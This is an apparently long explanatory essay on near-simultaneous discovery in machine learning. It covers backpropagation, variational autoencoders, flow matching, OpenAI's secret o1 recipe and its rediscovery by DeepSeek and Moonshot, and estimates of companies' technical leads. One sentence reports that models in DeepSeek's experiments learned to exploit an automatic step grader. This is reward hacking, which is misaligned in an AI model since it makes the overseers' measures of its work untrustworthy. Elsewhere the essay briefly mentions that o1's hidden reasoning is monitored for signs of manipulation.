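A low count of simultaneous papers in an open field is also compatible with a high rate of rediscovery in a secretive one. One of Huang's explanations for the low count is that researchers post preprints months before a conference, so a second team may read the first team's result and cite it instead of completing its own version. If the first team had kept the result secret, the second might have finished independently.

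*ShadowMiner v1* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that ideas in machine learning are easy to anticipate. The system generated 103 research hypotheses from literature published before January 2026, and 40 of them later appeared in other people's work. The number falls to 27 if only matches with a reliable publication date are counted. The rate varied from 17% to 67% between topics, so the choice of topics strongly affects the total. Proposing a hypothesis is also much easier than making it work.

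## Why machine learning produces near-simultaneous discoveries

Machine learning researchers have several times published the same idea within days or weeks of each other. Nobody knows how common this is, and Huang found very few matching pairs at a leading conference, but the dates of the famous cases are well documented. By contrast, at least seven people discovered backpropagation over about 22 years.

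| Idea | Independent discoverers | Dates | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | At least seven people | About 1965 to 1987 | 22 years |
| Variational autoencoder | Two groups | 20 December 2013 and 16 January 2014 | 27 days |
| Flow matching, rectified flow and stochastic interpolants | Three groups | 7 September to 6 October 2022 | 29 days |
| Attention to selected blocks of text | Two companies | 16 and 18 February 2025 | 2 days |

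The recent dates are those on which the groups posted their papers online.

### Seven discoveries of backpropagation

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, researchers repeatedly change each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. Backpropagation finds all these directions in one backward pass through the calculation. It starts from the error E. If a quantity u<sub>j</sub> feeds into later quantities u<sub>i</sub>, then

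∂E/∂u<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> (∂E/∂u<sub>i</sub>)(∂u<sub>i</sub>/∂u<sub>j</sub>)

so each step uses results that earlier steps of the backward pass have already produced.

Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of a network's parameters would affect its error. This typically takes as much computation as two or three runs of the network, however many parameters there are, according to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). The obvious alternative is to change one parameter at a time and rerun the network to see how the error changes, which takes n + 1 runs for n parameters. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English, had 18,629 parameters, so this method would have needed 18,630 runs for each update.

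| Date | Discoverer | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| About 1965 | Ostrovskii | Chemical processes |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Rounding errors in computer arithmetic |
| 1971 | Paul Werbos | A mathematical version of Freud's psychology |
| 1980 | Bert Speelpenning | Software that generates efficient code |
| 1982 | David Rumelhart | Neural networks |
| 1985 | David Parker | Neural networks |
| 1987 | Andreas Griewank | Optimisation |

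Most of these cases come from Griewank's *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012) and from interviews in Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*. The dates for Speelpenning and Parker are publication dates. The list could start earlier, since Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the method to work in control theory by Kelley in 1960 and Bryson in 1961. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls the general technique, automatic differentiation, perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature.

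Several of the discoverers of backpropagation did not know about the others. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, and Werbos's work attracted little attention until Parker found it. Griewank reached the method a year after Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in *Nature*. Rumelhart later counted at least three independent discoveries, and Hinton told critics that he had never claimed to have invented the method (Synced, 2020).

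Other people searched for such a method and failed. Bernard Widrow, who built some of the first learning machines around 1960, tried for years to train networks with more than one adjustable layer, and recalled that "we would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop". His artificial neurons jumped between two values, so a small change in a parameter usually had no effect on the output and didn't show which way to adjust it. Most researchers believed that real neurons worked this way. When Werbos proposed neurons with smooth outputs in the early 1970s, Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, told him that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator". More researchers with the same belief would probably not have found backprop much sooner.

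### Three recent coincidences

A variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a few numbers and to rebuild the image from them. It can then produce new images from new numbers. The compression involves a random draw, which backpropagation can't pass through directly. The solution is to write the random number as

z = μ + σε

where the network computes μ and σ, and the noise ε comes from outside. Backpropagation can then adjust μ and σ as usual.

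Kingma and Welling (2013), at the University of Amsterdam, published this method in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Less than a month later, Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), at DeepMind, published the same step in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, with a matrix in place of σ. Kingma and Welling show how to treat many kinds of random variable, while Rezende and colleagues concentrate on Gaussian noise and on networks with several random layers. A later version of the Amsterdam paper says that the DeepMind group worked independently, and the DeepMind paper cites the Amsterdam one. By June 2014 the two groups had written a paper together.

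The three methods of autumn 2022 also generate images, by moving a point of random noise gradually towards a picture. In the simplest version, researchers draw a straight line from a noise sample x<sub>0</sub> to a real image x<sub>1</sub>, choose a point on it, and train a network to predict the direction of travel:

x<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t)x<sub>0</sub> + t x<sub>1</sub>, with direction x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>0</sub>

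A group at the University of Texas at Austin called this rectified flow. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden at New York University described a more general family of paths, which they called stochastic interpolants. Yaron Lipman and colleagues at Meta called their version flow matching. The published versions of the New York and Meta papers each describe the other two projects as concurrent work with similar training objectives.

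In February 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published similar ways to reduce the computation that language models need for long texts. A standard model compares each word with every earlier word, so a text eight times as long needs about 64 times as many comparisons. Both new methods, DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention and Moonshot's Mixture of Block Attention, divide the text into blocks and train the model to compare each word only with those in a few relevant blocks. The papers appeared two days apart, too soon for either company to have developed its method from the other's paper.

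Publication dates can make discoveries look closer together than they were. Moonshot wrote that its Kimi chatbot was already using the method, so the company had found it some time before publishing. A group that sees a rival's paper also has good reason to post its own immediately.

### What brings the dates together

Shared code and preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before formal review, give many groups the same starting point. The three groups of 2022 all built on recent public work on image generators called diffusion models, much as physicists in Paris and New York started from the news of fission in January 1939. In the waiting-time model, shared work raises each searcher's rate of discovery but makes the searchers less independent.

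Common benchmarks increase the number of people trying to fix the same weakness. Both papers on the variational autoencoder tested their methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on a small set of photographs of one man's face. Rezende and colleagues listed 13 other results on the digits beside their own, so any reader could see which methods performed worse. All three groups of 2022 reported results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. These shared tests show that rivals measured success the same way, but not that a benchmark led them to the idea.

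Cheap, fast experiments let each searcher make discoveries at a higher rate. The set of faces held fewer than 2,000 images, so a university group could easily afford to train a network on it. Better software also helped, because programs such as PyTorch now carry out backpropagation automatically and researchers no longer have to derive the equations for each new design by hand. The 2025 case fits this explanation less well, because DeepSeek tested its method on a model with 27 billion parameters.

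The number of AI researchers has grown rapidly. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020), an analysis of a large preprint server, found that 46,097 people posted their first AI paper there in 2019, 29% of everyone who had posted one since 1993. Some were probably established researchers new to preprints, so the figure exaggerates the field's growth. *Position* (2024), an essay on negative results in machine learning, reports that yearly AI publications of all kinds more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, to almost 500,000. It argues that even in specialised areas, people are bound to work on the same problems and reach similar conclusions.

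Staff who move between companies raise the chance of a leak. They can also help each searcher make discoveries faster without revealing any particular secret, because they bring tacit knowledge of what is worth trying. The eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Google paper introducing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had all left the company by 2023. Such moves are easy to count, but it is hard to find out what people take with them. There is no sign that an employee carried the idea from one group to another in the three recent cases, although nobody outside DeepSeek and Moonshot can rule it out for theirs.

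Scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data, shows every company what to attempt next. Companies that scale their models in the same way also meet the same obstacles at about the same time. DeepSeek and Moonshot both wanted their models to read longer texts, and the number of comparisons this required became a problem for both. Scaling therefore leads more companies to search for the same solution, but it also makes testing a solution too expensive for most universities.

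### Size, tools or communication

Communication has become faster. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton remembered that researchers in his field were isolated during its unpopular years and shared unpublished ideas in small meetings. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found that AI preprints of 2014–2019 received their first citation after about 0.2 years on average, five times faster than those of 2000–2007. The recent figure is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers collected the preprints in February 2020 and could not count papers that were first cited later.

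Faster communication alone should make multiple discovery rarer. Suppose that other people find an idea at a combined rate of R a year, and that the field takes d years to hear about the first discovery. We would then expect

further independent discoveries = R × d

After Ostrovskii, six more people discovered backpropagation in 22 years, a rate of about 0.27 a year. If everybody had heard of the first discovery within 0.2 years, the expected number of further discoveries would have been 0.05, so backpropagation would almost certainly have had one discoverer.

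For an idea to have an average of one further discoverer within 0.2 years, R must be 5 a year, about 18 times the rate for backpropagation. Faster communication can explain why recent discoveries are so close together, since it prevents the late ones, but having a second discoverer at all in so short a time requires more searchers, a higher rate per searcher, or both. This calculation applies to ideas like the three recent ones, which are unusual, and most ideas in machine learning may still have a much lower R.

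The effect of the field's size is harder to separate from that of its tools. Minsky said in 1991 that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation, which he thought typically needed 100,000 repetitions. Better machines made the method worth looking for, which attracted more people. Widrow's experience suggests that having more researchers would have done little by itself while they shared a mistaken belief about neurons. Cheap experiments can correct such a belief because they let people try ideas they expect to fail.

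### Published ideas that nobody used

Even a published idea can take many years to reach the people who need it. Linnainmaa described the backward method in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970 and published some of the results in English in 1976. He presented it as a way to estimate rounding errors, and it attracted little interest until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

Werbos tried much harder to promote the idea. His committee at Harvard first doubted that it would work and later called it too trivial for a doctorate. He finally earned the degree in 1974 by applying it to political forecasting. In 1975 he gave his thesis to Laveen Kanal, an expert in pattern recognition, who let it get buried under other papers and later wondered whether a different title would have caught his attention. Werbos mentioned the method in a 1978 article, but the appendix explaining it was cut for lack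 of space.

People who understood backpropagation could also reject it. When Rumelhart told Hinton about it in 1982, Hinton argued that it wouldn't work. He spent more than a year on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, before returning to backpropagation. None of his students wanted to program it, so he did it himself in a weekend.

Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014) complained in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* that machine learning researchers still made little use of general software for calculating derivatives, although the technique behind it was older than backpropagation. A leaked AI technique may likewise go unused for a while, as the prisoner's warning about tabun did, but probably only until somebody shows an impressive result with it.

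Other results are hard to rediscover because the experiments cost so much. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published rules for predicting how language models improve with size, and advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. In March 2022 DeepMind, having trained more than 400 models, reported that developers should instead increase model size and training data together. Anyone could have thought to check the earlier advice, but few laboratories could afford the experiments, and no one published the correction for 26 months. Another company may have discovered it earlier and not published it.

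### When companies stop publishing

Some leading companies now publish much less about their methods. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety as the reasons.

A company that keeps an idea secret while the rest of the field stays open gains little time. Its rivals still share preprints and code, so they keep making discoveries at the same rate. If their combined rate of finding the idea independently is 5 times a year, there is less than a 1% chance that none of them will find it within a year.

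If most companies become secretive, the rate of rediscovery should fall, because each company has fewer of the others' results to build on. If it fell from 5 a year to 1, the expected wait for a rediscovery would rise from 2.4 months to a year. A leak rate of 50% a year would then shorten the wait by four months, compared with about a week at the higher rate of rediscovery. These rates are illustrative, and widespread secrecy is hard to maintain while companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish their methods.

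The effect also depends on how much it costs to test an idea. A university group can rediscover an idea that works on small models, whatever the large companies publish. Fewer people can discover a result that appears only in very large models, and most of them work for companies with a commercial reason to keep it secret. OpenAI's reasoning models became a test of this in 2024, when the company introduced them without explaining in detail how it had trained them.

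## Reasoning models: from OpenAI's o1 to its first rivals

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length, in what is known as a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It hid the full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each released a model that roughly matched o1 in its developer's own tests, and both companies described how they had trained their models. This is probably the best-dated case of a secret that an AI company kept on purpose.

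### Rewarding the right answer

Language models could already write out their reasoning before o1, and asking them to think step by step improved their answers. But a model that learns by imitating human solutions seldom learns to check itself, because people usually leave false starts and checks out of their written solutions. Reinforcement learning avoids this limitation by having the model try a problem many times and making the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely.

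OpenAI's algorithm is still secret, but DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts. A program checks the final answers, or runs the code that the model has written, and gives each attempt a reward r<sub>i</sub>. Nobody grades the working. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the others:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

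Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and the others less likely. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method works only if the model can already solve some of the problems.

Attempts at hard problems succeed more often when they include checking and changes of approach, so training makes these behaviors more common without anyone demonstrating them. DeepSeek called the model it trained this way R1-Zero. During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often.

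### What outsiders had to work with

In November 2023 the press reported that OpenAI had made progress on mathematical problems in a project called Q*, and later reports treated Q* as a forerunner of o1. These reports relied on unnamed sources, so November 2023 is only a rough date for OpenAI's internal result.

Rivals learned much more from the release of o1-preview. It proved that a reasoning model was possible, and OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), named large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought as the main ingredient. OpenAI also published eight full examples of the model's reasoning. In an October talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three contributors to o1 again credited reinforcement learning and described how the model splits problems into steps and corrects errors.

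For everything else, users saw only a summary of the reasoning. *o1* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reasons for this, which include user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

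Rivals could also read earlier papers. STaR, a method from 2022, had a model write its own solutions and then trained it on those that reached the right answer, which is close to what OpenAI announced. But other papers recommended grading every step of a solution, or searching through a tree of possible next steps, and OpenAI did not say which of these ideas its rivals could ignore.

### Fourteen months or four

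| Event | Date | Since the Q* reports | Since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports of Q* | November 2023 | – | – |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | About 10 months | – |
| A Shanghai team's model, trained on o1-mini's outputs | 22 November 2024 | 12 months | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | About 14 months | 130 days |

The rivals needed slightly less than the full 130 days. Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China's o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* (2025) reports that Moonshot had been releasing reasoning models since November 2024, beginning with k0-math, a model for mathematics. DeepSeek also released a preview of its model that month. A third Chinese company, StepFun, followed on 16 January with a model closer to o1-preview than to the full o1. The table omits any company that found the method earlier but did not announce it.

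The interval from the public release is much shorter mainly because the release showed rivals that reinforcement learning worked. Before September 2024, they had only rumours, and reinforcement learning was one of many ideas they could have spent their computing power on. Soviet physicists were in a similar position after March 1954, when they knew that a very large hydrogen bomb was possible.

The rivals had also done some of their work before 12 September. DeepSeek had already introduced its scoring method in an earlier paper on mathematics, so the 130 days don't cover all the work that went into R1.

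Better starting models helped too. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reports that its first experiments failed because the models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 671 billion parameters, which it released only in December 2024. Even if DeepSeek had had OpenAI's full recipe in November 2023, it might have had to wait for a strong enough model, so secrecy may not account for all 14 months.

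If OpenAI had published its recipe with o1-preview, rivals would still have needed some weeks to prepare problems and train their models, so keeping the recipe secret after the release delayed them by less than 130 days. OpenAI probably gained more from keeping the whole result private for ten months before the release, but it could not sell the model without revealing that such a model was possible.

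Once DeepSeek had the idea, it did not need a facility on the scale of a plutonium plant. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model.

### The O1 Replication Journey

A team based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published its attempts as it went along. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, covered the period from 12 September to 8 October. They began with OpenAI's eight examples and found that o1 wrote more on harder problems and used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" when it changed course. They also asked two doctoral students in mathematics to map how the model had reasoned. They concluded that a model should learn from solutions that include wrong turns and corrections, and they tried four ways of producing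 them:

- They built a tree of possible steps, had a model grade each step, and combined wrong and right branches into one long solution.
- They let a model choose at each point whether to continue, go back, reflect or stop.
- They had one model reason while another criticised it.
- They had people write down everything they thought while solving a problem.

Qin and colleagues trained a small model on just 327 long solutions, and it scored about 8 percentage points higher on a mathematics test than after training on direct solutions. They offered what they called a hypothesis about why o1's long reasoning works, and they did not claim to have matched o1. They had correctly identified what o1's reasoning looked like, but they were trying to write good examples for a model to imitate. DeepSeek later showed that a strong enough model can find such reasoning on its own if it is rewarded for right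 answers.

The team's interest in tree search and step-by-step grading was reasonable, since DeepSeek also tried both. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit an automatic grader. Tree search struggled because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game. In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1, still presented search as one of two central elements. OpenAI's most useful secret may have been that rivals could do without these methods, although nobody outside the company can confirm that o1 does without them.

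By 22 November the Shanghai team had taken a shortcut, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2* (2024) describes how they prompted o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, to expand its summaries into something like the hidden reasoning, then trained a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on the results. That model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview.

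A lead of one problem means very little. o1-mini, the model the team had copied, is a better comparison, and it solved 21. The experiment still shows that hiding the reasoning protected it only partly, because customers could recover enough of it from the summaries to improve another model. But the team had not learned how OpenAI trained o1. It also warned in its report that other groups were using distillation without admitting it.

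### How R1 and k1.5 compare

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek used its results to make R1 in several stages. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up examples and then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems. It next trained the model on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them on subjects other than reasoning, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning for general use.

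| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Reinforcement learning, in several stages | The same |
| Updating the model | Scores each attempt against the others in its group | A variant of online mirror descent, which limits how far each update moves the model |
| Length of reasoning | Grew during training | Grew, but with a penalty for unnecessary length |
| Material | Text | Text and images |
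| Tree search and step-by-step grading | Tried and dropped | Not used |

Neither model used tree search or step-by-step grading. Pandaily treated this as a possible weakness, but it now looks more like the main thing the models had in common. Both companies found that a simple method was enough and differed mostly in how they carried it out.

R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. On the 2025 contest, held after R1's release, R1 averaged 11.3 problems out of 15 and o1 averaged 12. By then OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, so its rivals had caught up with a model it was about to replace.

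### How independent was the rediscovery?

Both companies knew that o1 worked and that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, and both could study the published examples. They still had to find for themselves a reward that worked, a model strong enough to learn from it, and a way to keep training stable over thousands of steps. DeepSeek credits two researchers, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewards for final answers alone produce long reasoning.

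That finding can be stated in one sentence, so it could also have leaked. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) mentions rumours that OpenAI trained o1 the way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, without first showing it worked examples. It also argues that a new recipe seldom protects a company for long, because the knowledge usually gets out through an existence proof or a leak. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek or Moonshot received OpenAI's recipe. DeepSeek also describes failed experiments, as one would expect from a company that didn't have the recipe.

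The supplement reports that DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. The wording leaves it unclear whether the experiment also came before o1, which would suggest that DeepSeek found the effect even earlier. Probably only the Alibaba model did, because the results include the AIME of February 2025 and the stated purpose was to use a model that could not have seen o1's reasoning.

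### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged in the paper's supplement that its base model had learned from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text intentionally.

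Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that this rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications had shown that DeepSeek's recipe probably works without them. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders can't settle the question directly.

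The scores at each stage show where copying could have made a difference. ArenaHard tests how well a model handles open-ended requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 53.6 |
| Base model after the first few thousand examples | 59.0% | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.2 |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 75.6 |
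| Final R1 | 79.8% | 92.3 |

Examples copied from OpenAI can't explain most of R1's ability in mathematics. R1-Zero scored nearly as high as R1 on the AIME with no worked examples after its basic training, only feedback on whether its answers were correct and in the right format. Training on the first few thousand examples produced a model that scored much lower than R1-Zero, so those examples would not account for R1's result even if they had come from OpenAI.

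The base model is harder to rule out as a source of help from OpenAI, because its web data may have included worked solutions from OpenAI's models. Those solutions could have made correct attempts more frequent at the start and given reinforcement learning more to build on. DeepSeek answered this objection with its experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B. After reinforcement learning, that model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This shows that the method works without exposure to o1's reasoning, but not that DeepSeek would have reached 78% with a cleaner base model.

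Distillation could explain more of R1's manner with users. Most of R1's improvement over R1-Zero was in following instructions and giving answers that people like, and DeepSeek used examples to train it for this. In its January paper, DeepSeek wrote that it had obtained some of the first examples by "directly prompting models", without naming the models in that passage. According to the supplement, R1-Zero produced the reasoning, and DeepSeek's own V3 model and human annotators rewrote it. Some of the later examples came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for V3, and DeepSeek has not published those either.

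DeepSeek's experiments with distillation show that OpenAI had good reason to hide o1's reasoning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on R1's outputs, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%. Access to a strong model's full reasoning was therefore more useful to smaller developers than knowing the training method. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters. The licence also lets other developers train on R1's outputs, so they could learn from its full reasoning and no longer had to reconstruct o1's from summaries.

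## How much of an AI company's lead rests on secrets

A company can lead its rivals because it knows something they don't, or because it has more computing power, better data or more skilled engineers. OpenAI's early lead in reasoning models came partly from a secret technique, but that is one example from one company. Estimates of the lead that such secrets generally give range from a few months to several years.

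### Years ahead, or two and a half months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that algorithmic secrets could keep American companies years ahead of Chinese ones. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. If American companies kept these improvements to themselves, he thought, the advantage could easily equal having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, or two to four years of progress at that rate. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips perhaps tripled Chinese companies' computing costs.

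He also thought the companies guarded these secrets very badly. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, and researchers talked about them at parties. In 2024 he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. But he considered the secrets defensible, because only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement a particular breakthrough, and trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. His historical example was the American graphite measurement. He believed that keeping it secret doomed the German bomb project, but Park and colleagues' recalculation makes it a weak precedent.

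His view is hard to test against events. If Chinese companies fall years behind, the secrets mattered. If they keep up, the secrets may have leaked, as he predicted, or rivals may have rediscovered them, or there may have been few worth stealing.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety outside the large companies, thinks that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce" (*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, 2026). He asked himself how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company. His median guess was 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked gave similar answers.

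That figure covers everything an employee learns that helps with safety, including how a company trains its models to behave well and how far its managers can be trusted, so it doesn't measure how long a technique stays secret. Shlegeris also hears a lot of industry gossip, so a less well-connected outsider would gain more from the job. He thinks algorithms have historically been the least important part of what insiders know.

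His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. He names a few exceptions, including OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning on chains of thought. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it, which suggests that a company may not realise which of its techniques are secret.

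### Measuring the secret sauce

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much companies' own techniques contribute. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly open-weight ones from a public leaderboard. For each model they needed its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and the computing power used to train it. They estimated the latter with a standard formula:

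training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI rarely publish these numbers, so the researchers used a website's estimates for 16 models.

They then fitted one equation to all the models. If y is a model's score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing, and c is its training compute, then

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>c</sub> log<sub>10</sub>(c) + period effect + company effect + residual

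The left-hand side, the log-odds of the score, corrects for the fact that a point is harder to gain near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Each term on the right captures a different source of performance:

- β<sub>c</sub> measures scale. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79.
- The period effect measures shared progress, meaning how much better models became across the field at the same compute. The researchers divided the data into three periods.
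- The company effect measures how much better one developer's models are than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. Ten large developers have their own effects, and the rest fall into groups by size.
- The residual is whatever is left over for an individual model.

Dividing an effect by β<sub>c</sub> shows how much extra compute would have the same result:

equivalent compute factor = 10<sup>effect / β<sub>c</sub></sup>

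Microsoft's effect, for example, is 1.407. Dividing that by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60, so its models score as if they had used about 60 times as much compute as they did. DeepSeek's factor is 2.3. Shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which is close to Aschenbrenner's rate when measured from the middle of each period. But all of that gain appears between the first and second periods, so the match may be a coincidence.

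Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and differences between companies explain 14%. The largest share, 47%, is unexplained. Among models from the same company, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after the researchers adjusted for release period.

#### At the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain the rise in the best score from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also used it to explain the fall in the compute needed to score at least 15%, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

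| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model's score rises from 30% to 85% | Compute for a score of at least 15% falls 50-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, as reported | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, enough to account for the whole improvement at the frontier. Compute accounts for an estimated 80–90% of frontier performance. Below the frontier, company techniques and shared progress mattered about equally, and together they made up for a large cut in compute. Results on a mathematics test were similar, though company techniques mattered somewhat more.

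The frontier result explains how the best models improved over two years, but not why one company is ahead of another at a given moment. Scale doesn't explain a gap between two companies with the same computing power, and a modest technical advantage could decide which one leads. Aschenbrenner's argument is about that kind of gap. The result does count against his view where a rival has far less computing power, since a rival that knew every secret would still need the hardware to reach the frontier.

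The study is least informative about the companies whose secrets interest people most. OpenAI's estimated factor is about 10, but the standard error implies a rough 95% range from one-fifth to more than 500. In the full sample, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is statistically distinguishable from small developers. The main analysis also omits the best-documented secret in the field, because it leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, for which the data don't cover the computing power used while answering. With these models added, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than anything else.

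### What the company effect contains

Mertens and colleagues use "secret sauce" for anything that makes a company's models consistently better at a given level of compute, including high-quality data, fine-tuning, teacher models and engineering skill. Only some of this is secret. Good engineering, for example, is largely tacit knowledge. A technique can also be public but little used, as backpropagation was for years, and it would look the same in the equation as a secret one.

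The most efficient companies, such as Microsoft and Nvidia, built small models with the help of other models. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models and published papers about the approach. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron is only enough to train a model of its size on about 100 billion tokens, so it evidently excludes the compute used to train the larger model and makes Nvidia look more efficient than it was.

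Company effects may also reflect how much a developer prepared its models for the test. If the training data included questions like those in MMLU-Pro, the models would look more efficient without being more useful.

Other features of the method could also hide the effects of secrets. The study gives each company one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years, so a technique that only one company used for six months would appear mostly in the residuals of a few models. Once rivals adopted it, its effect would be counted as shared progress. The study can therefore detect a lasting advantage much better than a series of short ones. It may also attribute the effects of some secrets to scale, because a company needs a lot of unpublished know-how to keep a very large training run stable.

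### How far open-weight models trail

Another way to judge a company's lead is by how long others take to match its models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score.

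The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

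| Measurement | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI | Open-weight models of January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

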